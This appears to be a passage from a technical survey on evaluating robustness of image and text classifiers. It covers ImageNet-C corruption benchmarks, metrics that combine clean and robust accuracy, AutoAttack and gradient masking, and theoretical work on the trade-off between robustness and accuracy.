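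Adversarial training complies with the rule against training on the test corruptions, since none of the 75 corruptions is adversarial. But an adversarial perturbation that slightly changes every pixel looks more like noise than fog. If most of the improvement in mCE from adversarial fine-tuning comes from the noise corruptions, that similarity is a plausible explanation.

### Measuring the overlap

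In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested how much this similarity matters. They first trained CIFAR-10 models with different image edits and tested them on motion blur, which none of the models had seen. Geometric edits such as shifting helped a lot, but colour edits didn't help. The training procedure overlaid several edited copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look blurred.

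They then built a measure of similarity. For any image transform $t$, let $\phi(t)$ be the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary trained network. The distance from an augmentation scheme $p_a$ to a corruption $p_c$ is

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[\phi(c)]\big\|,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large random sample of edits from the scheme. The formula takes the minimum rather than the average because a model needs to see only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture had fallen almost to zero.

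"On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" compares 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic image edits. It measures the distance in feature space between the images each scheme produces and each test corruption. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and test error was above 0.6; brightness was one of the exceptions. Error on a corruption therefore tends to be lower when the training images resemble it, so removing the exact test corruptions from training is not enough to make a test fair.

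Mintun and colleagues built an alternative called ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") to test how far published gains depend on the benchmark. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including checkerboard patches, sparkles and wave patterns, and kept the ten that were least like ImageNet-C by their measure. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would have about the same error on both sets, and fixed the selection before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The table shows average error in percent and the gain over ordinary training calculated from it.

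| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on C | Gain on C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (images repainted in other styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (noise from a network trained to fool the classifier) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
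| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage and AugMix keeps more than half. ANT is the closest of these methods to adversarial training, and it keeps about 40%. (For ANT and DeepAugment, Mintun and colleagues used models that other groups had trained with different settings, so the baseline is not an exact match.)

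The new set does not seem to be harder in general. Five models whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation, such as more training data or a different architecture, did not consistently do worse on it. Their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points.

Similarity doesn't explain everything, since Stylized-ImageNet lost most of its gain even though repainted photographs don't resemble any particular ImageNet-C corruption. The new set is also no more definitive than the old one. Without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues compare this to learning from a tiny dataset, with around ten basic edits as the training set and 15 corruptions as the test set. They recommend a separate validation set of dissimilar corruptions, and say the four official extras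 are too similar to the test set for this purpose.

### Why published scores may not be comparable

Mintun and colleagues report an average error of 58.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, while Rusak and colleagues report 60.8%. Training settings may explain some of the gap, but the two groups also tested on different images. Rusak and colleagues used the public download, while Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory during the test.

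The public ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so images with Gaussian noise also have slight JPEG damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that this damage can greatly affect accuracy, even though people can barely see it. An Inception v3 network trained on images with Gaussian noise was tested on the most severe level of this noise. It was right 57% of the time when the noise was added in memory and 10% of the time on the public files.

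Testing on corrupted images in memory rather than on JPEG files can change how effective a training method appears. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, training with noise raised Inception v3's accuracy by 27.2 points in memory (from 40.3% to 67.5%), but by only 3.7 points on the JPEG files (from 36.6% to 40.3%). Compression does not always erase the benefit, since Rusak and colleagues obtained their large gains on the JPEG files, with a different network and a different mix of clean and noisy images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) counts corruptions on disk and in memory as separate tests, which is the safest approach.

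Image size also affects how the benchmark is used. Schneider and colleagues shrink clean ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out the central 224 by 224, but they use ImageNet-C images unchanged because the files are already cropped. A network that expects another size needs either a different version of the benchmark or an extra resizing step, which can smooth away some of the noise. Many papers rely on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are 32 by 32, but results on images that small are a poor substitute for results on larger ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2018 that robustness on corrupted 32 by 32 images did not predict robustness on larger images.

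Even the AlexNet error rates in the denominator of mCE can vary. Fischer and Alemi note that papers have used slightly different procedures, and they took their AlexNet rates from another group's work instead of the original paper. Average accuracy avoids this problem if the paper covers all 15 corruptions and five severities.

### Adapting to the test images

Procedures differ most in how they handle batch normalisation, a component of many image networks. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from the signals passing through it and divides them by a standard deviation, both normally computed from the training images. Fog or noise shifts the signals, so the stored values no longer match them and later layers receive inputs on a different scale from the one they were trained on.

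Schneider and colleagues replaced the stored numbers with ones computed from the corrupted test images. This requires no labels and no further training. When only a few images are available, they blend the old and new values:

$$\bar{\mu}=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images and $N$ sets how much weight the training mean keeps. The variance follows the same rule. For an ordinary ResNet-50, mCE fell from 76.7 to 71.4 with one image, to 65.0 with eight and to 62.2 with all 50,000. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports significant gains from the same idea.

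An ordinary ResNet-50 with this adjustment beats an unadjusted AugMix (65.3) or ANT (63.4), so a fair comparison has to treat both models the same way. Adaptation can also reverse rankings. ANT is ahead of AugMix without it, but with full adaptation AugMix leads, with 51.0 to ANT's 53.6.

Whether adapted scores are realistic depends on the application. In the original protocol, the model classifies each image separately, so it cannot adapt to a corruption shared by a whole batch, such as fog. Schneider and colleagues argue that this underestimates robustness in settings such as medical imaging, where a scanner repeatedly produces the same distortion. When they shuffled the corruptions and severities together, adaptation barely reduced error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. It also gave no benefit to networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it cannot be applied to networks without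 batch normalisation, because it works by replacing stored normalisation statistics.

### Attacks, other shifts and real damage

A model that scores well on ImageNet-C can still have little protection against an adversary. Rusak and colleagues attacked their noise-trained ResNet-50 with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale and too small to see. Its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 28.1%, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 under the same attack.

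ImageNet-C also leaves out most of the ways in which real photographs differ from a training set, such as unusual viewpoints, unfamiliar backgrounds and new styles. Full adaptation, which cut ResNet-50's mCE by 14.5 points, did not help on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them. Gains from training methods transfer somewhat better. Schneider and colleagues tested several methods on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on ImageNet-R, but the size of the gain was hard to predict. DeepAugment and a combination of ANT with Stylized-ImageNet have nearly equal mCEs (60.4 and 60.7), but their errors on ImageNet-R are 57.8% and 53.8%. The combination includes training on repainted photographs, so its lower error may again come from training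 images that resemble the test images.

There is little evidence on whether robustness gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to photographs with real blur, noise or bad weather, and the findings conflict. Mintun and colleagues report that two studies from 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached conflicting conclusions. They suggest that both could be right, because the studies used different synthetic and real images, and gains may carry over only where the synthetic images resemble the real ones. They did not test this explanation on real photographs.

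## How robustness and clean accuracy are reported together

AdvGLUE and ImageNet-C measure only robustness, which trades off against clean accuracy. Papers combine the two numbers in several ways that can rank the same models differently.

Let $a(f)$ be the clean accuracy of a model $f$, and $r(f)$ its accuracy on altered inputs, which may be an AdvGLUE score, the average accuracy on ImageNet-C or the accuracy under an attack. (mCE is not an accuracy, so the formulas below do not apply to it directly.)

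### Two columns and a baseline

The simplest report prints $a(f)$ and $r(f)$ side by side. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, do this for a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Two columns show a trade-off only if the table also includes a baseline $f_0$, which gives two changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=a(f)-a(f_0),\qquad \Delta_{\text{robust}}=r(f)-r(f_0).$$

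*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compares an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. The ordinary model classified 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but none after PGD had altered them at $\epsilon=4/255$. The adversarially trained model scored 62.4% on clean images and 35.5% on altered ones, a loss of 13.7 points and a gain of 35.5.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that papers on robust models almost never include an ordinary model as a baseline. The gap in clean accuracy also depends heavily on which baseline is used. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel took from RobustBench are on average 17.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best published ordinary model, but only 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Even the 8.5-point gap does not come from a strictly matched comparison, because Bunzel used published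 accuracies for the ordinary networks, which may have been trained with different data or settings.

### The gap and the share retained

Two common measures combine a model's own scores without using a baseline:

$$\text{gap}(f)=a(f)-r(f),\qquad \text{share retained}(f)=\frac{r(f)}{a(f)}.$$

*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) reports mean corruption error (mCE) alongside the retention rate, which is ImageNet-C accuracy divided by clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.1% on clean images and 39.2% on ImageNet-C, a gap of 36.9 points and a retention rate of 52%.

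Like relative mCE, both measures can improve because clean accuracy fell. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) warns that a classifier may close the gap while its accuracy on both test sets falls. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap and retains 100% of its clean accuracy.

This happens in practice too. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned an image model to recognise 196 kinds of car. They did this once with a fixed perturbation radius of 4/255 and once with a radius that rose gradually to 4/255.

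| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12.7% | 4.9% | 7.8 | 39% |
| Rising | 73.4% | 19.1% | 54.3 | 26% |

The fixed-radius model is far worse on both kinds of input, yet it has the smaller gap and retains the larger share.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on altered images as well, even if nobody tried to make it robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore defines effective robustness as the accuracy on altered inputs beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

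$$\rho(f)=r(f)-\beta\big(a(f)\big).$$

To find the prediction $\beta$, researchers take models trained without any robustness method (78 ImageNet models in that paper), plot $r$ against $a$, and fit a line. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains, they fit it after converting both accuracies with the logit function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

$$\text{logit}(x)=\ln(x)-\ln(1-x),\qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(a)=k\,\text{logit}(a)+c.$$

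Here $k$ is the slope of the line and $c$ its intercept.

Effective robustness is reliable only if the fitted line accurately predicts robust accuracy from clean accuracy. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, the fit was almost perfect ($r^2=1.00$). On ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, the trend bent sharply at ResNet-50's own accuracy, so the researchers had to fit two separate pieces. AdvGLUE's examples were filtered in a similar way, and clean scores predicted AdvGLUE scores poorly among the six models of 2021, so effective robustness would probably be unreliable on AdvGLUE.

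Effective robustness also adds little information for strong attacks on images. If ordinary networks all score about zero under PGD, the predicted score is about zero at every clean accuracy, so $\rho(f)$ is approximately $r(f)$.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the original measure relies on a single clean test set, which is a problem when models have different training data. A model trained on other photographs may have low ImageNet accuracy simply because its training images differ from ImageNet's. The line then predicts low accuracy on altered images too, and the model can appear robust by exceeding that prediction.

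### Four invented models

Suppose ordinary models follow a line with $k=1$ and $c=-\ln 4$. The odds of a correct answer on altered inputs are then a quarter of the odds on clean ones. A model with 80% clean accuracy (odds of 4 to 1) would be predicted to have 50% accuracy on altered inputs (odds of 1 to 1).

The models below are invented. A is an ordinary model, and B, C and D are copies of A that each had a different kind of adversarial fine-tuning. Accuracies are in percent, and bold marks the best value in each column except the prediction column.

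| Model | Clean | Altered | Gap | Share retained | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **80** | 50 | 30 | 62.5% | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 75 | **57** | 18 | 76.0% | 42.9 | +14.1 |
| C | 60 | 48 | 12 | **80.0%** | 27.3 | **+20.7** |
| D | 20 | 12 | **8** | 60.0% | 5.9 | +6.1 |

Only A and B are worth using, although every model is best by some measure. C has the highest effective robustness and retains the largest share of its clean accuracy when inputs are altered, but it is less accurate than the ordinary model on both clean and altered inputs.

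Under the criterion in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, effective robustness and relative robustness (the $\Delta_{\text{robust}}$ defined above) should both be positive. C fails because its relative robustness is −2. B passes with a relative robustness of +7, but it loses 5 points of clean accuracy, which neither measure reports directly.

The choice between A and B depends on how common altered inputs are. If they make up a share $q$ of all inputs, a model's overall accuracy is $(1-q)\,a+q\,r$, which is $80-30q$ for A and $75-18q$ for B. If all errors are equally harmful, B is better only when $q$ is above about 42%. The threshold is lower if errors under attack are more harmful than other errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks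 are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

### The Pareto frontier

A and B form the Pareto frontier of the four models. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both scores and better on one:

$$\mathcal{F}=\{f:\ \text{no } g \text{ has } a(g)\ge a(f)\ \text{and}\ r(g)\ge r(f),\ \text{with one inequality strict}\}.$$

Each training method has its own frontier, which researchers can trace by training models at several radii $\epsilon$, or with several weights $\lambda$ on the clean loss, and testing them all under the same conditions. For adversarial robustness, this means keeping the test radius fixed while the training radius varies.

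Comparing two methods at one setting each can be misleading, so a reliable comparison needs each method's full curve of clean against robust accuracy. Suppose method P gives 85% clean and 40% robust accuracy, while method Q gives 80% and 50%. P seems to lose less clean accuracy, but Q might reach 86% and 42% with a smaller training radius, which would be better than P on both.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) summarises a frontier by the area under it. This makes many methods easy to compare, but a method can gain area in a region where clean accuracy is too low to be useful. Ngnawé and colleagues instead average a single model's accuracy over all test radii from zero to the target and call the result expected robustness.

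### Conditions for a fair comparison

These measures isolate the effect of adversarial training only if the two models are otherwise alike, including in their pretrained starting point and training data. Extra data improves both clean and robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues mark the leaderboard entries that used it. A robust model trained with extra data may match the clean accuracy of an ordinary model trained without it, making it seem that adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy.

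Compute is harder to equalise. With the same number of passes through the data, PGD training uses several times as much computation as ordinary training. With equal computation, the ordinary model gets several times as many updates and may overfit. The safest solution is to report two ordinary baselines, one matched on passes through the data and the other on computation.

Trying more settings for a new method than for the baseline can create a false gain, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If ten equally good settings had independent errors, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or nearly 3 points for the average over AdvGLUE's development set. The real bias is smaller because all ten settings are tested on the same items, so their errors are partly correlated. The baseline should be tuned over as many settings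 as the new method.

For the same reason, researchers should use data other than the benchmark to choose $\epsilon$, $\lambda$ and which saved checkpoint to test. For ImageNet-C, they could use a set of corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. For AdvGLUE, even GLUE's development set is a doubtful choice, because AdvGLUE's sentences are mostly altered versions of sentences in that set. A better option would be to hold out part of GLUE's training set and generate new adversarial examples from it.

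Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If run $i$ of the robust method and run $i$ of the baseline share a seed and differ by $d_i$ points, a 95% confidence interval for the average difference over $m$ seeds is

$$\bar d\ \pm\ t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $t$ is a constant that depends on $m$. With five seeds $t$ is 2.78, so differences that vary by 1 point give a margin of about 1.2 points.

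The limited number of test items adds uncertainty that more seeds cannot remove. If two models have similar scores and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items, the 95% margin for the difference is 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 2.1 on the 872 development sentences of SST-2 and 3.7 on the 277 pairs of RTE. An unchanged clean score on RTE is thus consistent with a loss of more than 3 points. To support a claim that adversarial fine-tuning does not reduce clean accuracy, the confidence interval for $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ must exclude every loss large enough to matter in practice.

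The last condition is a random-noise control, a third model trained on inputs with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones. Comparing this model with the adversarial one shows what the search for harmful perturbations contributed. The control is especially important for ImageNet-C, where Rusak and colleagues raised accuracy by 10 points with Gaussian noise alone.

### Why a fixed test set cannot establish adversarial robustness

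A fair comparison on AdvGLUE can show that a model does better on AdvGLUE's sentences. Adversarial robustness is a stronger property. For $n$ test inputs and a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as

$$r_{\text{adv}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so an input counts as correct only if the model is right under every perturbation in $S$. A fixed test set contains only one perturbation per item, chosen before the model existed.

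More random tests would not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an adversary searching for one may succeed. This limitation doesn't apply to ImageNet-C, because corruption robustness is an average, which a large sample estimates well.

New attacks on the model under test can also miss its weaknesses. PGD uses the gradient to find harmful perturbations, and some defences make the gradient useless without removing those perturbations. This is called gradient masking. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but the probabilities then round to 0 or 1, so the gradient of the usual loss vanishes and PGD can't use it to choose a direction.

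### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such failures without manual tuning. It runs four attacks on the model under test:

- **APGD with the usual loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size, which starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves when progress stalls. After each halving the search resumes from the best point so far.
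- **APGD with a loss that ignores scale.** It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB.** It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- **Square Attack.** It searches at random using only the model's output scores, so gradient masking does not affect it.

In its basic form, the scale-free loss in the second attack is

$$L_{\text{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

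where $z_y$ is the output score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom equally and leaves the loss unchanged.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models this way and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

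Testing with AutoAttack can change the conclusion about a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network had much better published figures than Mądry and colleagues' network for both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. When tested with AutoAttack, it is still more accurate than theirs on clean images but much less accurate on attacked ones.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as published | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
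|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| A later defence | 92.8% | 66.9% | 26.9% |

AutoAttack adapts its step size to each model, but it isn't fully adaptive because it isn't designed around a particular defence. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) takes a more thorough approach, with separate attacks for each of thirteen published defences. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from stronger attacks. It excludes randomised models and others whose robustness standard attacks tend to overestimate.

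AutoAttack is also slow, so researchers often run it on a sample. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on samples of this size is about 3 points, so the reported robust accuracy is much less precise than the clean accuracy.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at $\epsilon=8/255$, because even simple detectors notice its perturbations. This is a reasonable argument about which attacks would succeed in practice, but a detector does not make the classifier itself more robust, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to evade it too.

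AutoAttack has no direct equivalent for text because it makes small changes to pixel values. The closest test for a model that does well on AdvGLUE is to run attacks such as TextFooler against that model and have people check the altered sentences.

### Checking a claim of robustness at no clean cost

1. Look for an ordinary model with the same starting point, data and tuning effort. Another robust model, or a score copied from an earlier paper, is not a substitute.
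2. Find both accuracies for both models, since a gap, a share or an effective robustness score can hide a loss.
3. Check how large a clean loss the confidence interval still allows.
4. Check which data the researchers used to choose $\epsilon$ and the checkpoint.
5. See whether random noise of the same size gives the same gain.
6. If the claim is about adversarial robustness, look for new attacks on the finished model that differ from the one used in training. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing as the test radius grows; if it doesn't, the attack is probably failing.

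## Theoretical arguments on whether robustness must cost accuracy

When adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the cause may be the data itself, the network, the training method or a shortage of examples. The loss is unavoidable only if the cause is the data itself. Experiments on real images rarely separate these causes, because nobody knows how accurate the best possible robust classifier would be. Theorists have therefore built small artificial problems in which they can calculate that accuracy.

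### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much training data it has. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

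Each weak feature is random noise with a small mean, $\eta y$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but averaging many cancels most of the noise. With $d=10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta=0.03$, the average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If the strong feature is right only 95% of the time, a classifier that maximises clean accuracy will rely mainly on the weak ones.

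Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon=2\eta=0.06$. Moving all the weak features against the label shifts their mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which gives them the same distribution as the weak features of the other class. The averaging classifier is then right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this problem any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

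$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta\qquad\text{when }\epsilon\ge 2\eta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

Counting cases shows where the 19% comes from. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on at most 1% of inputs, so on at least four-fifths of that 5% it must follow the weak features. After the attack, the other 95% of inputs have a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones, which makes them look exactly like clean inputs of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and now this is a mistake. It gets at most 20% of the 95% right, or 19% of all inputs. (Inputs whose strong feature was already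 wrong add nothing to this maximum.)

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both clean and attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, produces this solution, while ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 4 or 5 points in this setting.

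The result requires that the strong feature be imperfect, that the weak features together predict the label better than it does, and that the radius be large enough to reverse the weak features. At $\epsilon=0.015$, half of $\eta$, the averaging classifier in the example would still classify 93% of attacked inputs correctly, with no loss of clean accuracy. The result also depends on the norm. Changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 6, whereas reversing the strong feature takes a length of only 2, so an $\ell_2$ attacker could reverse the strong feature more easily than the weak ones.

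The theorem therefore shows that some distributions force a trade-off, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states it the same way. Newer proofs show similar trade-offs in other artificial problems. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the networks behind language models. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training at any radius above zero lowers this model's clean accuracy by a fixed amount, except in one special case where there is no loss. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies "hard" examples, whose class signal is smaller than $\epsilon$. Adding more of them to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. The proof depends on the signal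 being smaller than $\epsilon$, much as the bound of Tsipras and colleagues depends on $\epsilon\ge2\eta$.

Whether photographs contain such weak features is an empirical question. Tsipras and colleagues checked linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored the weakest. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial training by showing it only the better-correlated pixels. These results match the construction, but adversarial training barely reduces clean accuracy on MNIST. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists the idea among the explanations of the trade-off, alongside a related proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that models rely on patterns that predict the class but can be destroyed by small perturbations.

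### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The first part, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the error on clean inputs. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it.

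"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates a severe conflict with a line from 0 to 1 on which the correct label switches after every interval of length $\epsilon$. The best classifier for clean inputs follows every switch and has no clean error, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

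The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't itself imply a trade-off. If training could reduce boundary error without raising clean error, there would be none. Its practical value is that it suggests a training objective with separate terms for the two errors. Zhang and colleagues call their method TRADES:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\right].$$

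The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the predictions on a clean input and its perturbed version, regardless of the correct label. The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how hard training pushes the boundary away from the data. This $\lambda$ is different from the mixing weight used for clean and adversarial losses. As $1/\lambda$ approaches zero, TRADES becomes ordinary training, and as it grows without limit, the best solution approaches a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. SMART, a fine-tuning method for text, applies a similar smoothness penalty to embeddings.

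The table shows how the weight affects error on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=0.031$, or about 8/255. The errors are percentages calculated from the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for an 18-layer network under PGD.

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 42.3 | 55.3 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, at $\epsilon=0.1$, going through the full range of weights lowers clean accuracy from 99.41% to 99.16% and raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained therefore varies greatly between datasets, and with the weight on a single dataset.

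Standard adversarial training contains a comparable penalty, although it doesn't appear explicitly in the formula. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty called nonlocal total variation, which roughly measures how much a classifier's output varies over distances of $\epsilon$. The penalty is larger for a model that needs a winding boundary to classify clean inputs correctly than for one that needs only a smooth boundary.

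### Whether a robust and accurate classifier exists for images

If every pair of images from different classes is more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no perturbed image can lie within $\epsilon$ of images from two classes, so some classifier can label every perturbed image correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this separation in the $\ell_\infty$ norm on datasets including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

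| Dataset | Usual $\epsilon$ | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Distance divided by $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Test images were slightly farther still from training images of other classes. The radius for Restricted ImageNet is small, but the distance would be more than 11 times $\epsilon$ even if $\epsilon$ were 4/255.

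Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate under any perturbation up to size $r$. Their classifier assigns an input to the nearest class, measured to that class's nearest possible member. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. Moving it by $r$ can raise the first distance to at most $r$ and lower the others to no less than $r$, so no other class is nearer than its own. They conclude that the trade-off for images is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

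This conclusion goes beyond what was measured. Constructing the classifier in the proof requires every possible member of each class, and no training set contains them all. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample does not guarantee separation in the whole distribution, but they expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets. They also object that the classes defined by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because unbounded Gaussian noise makes them overlap.

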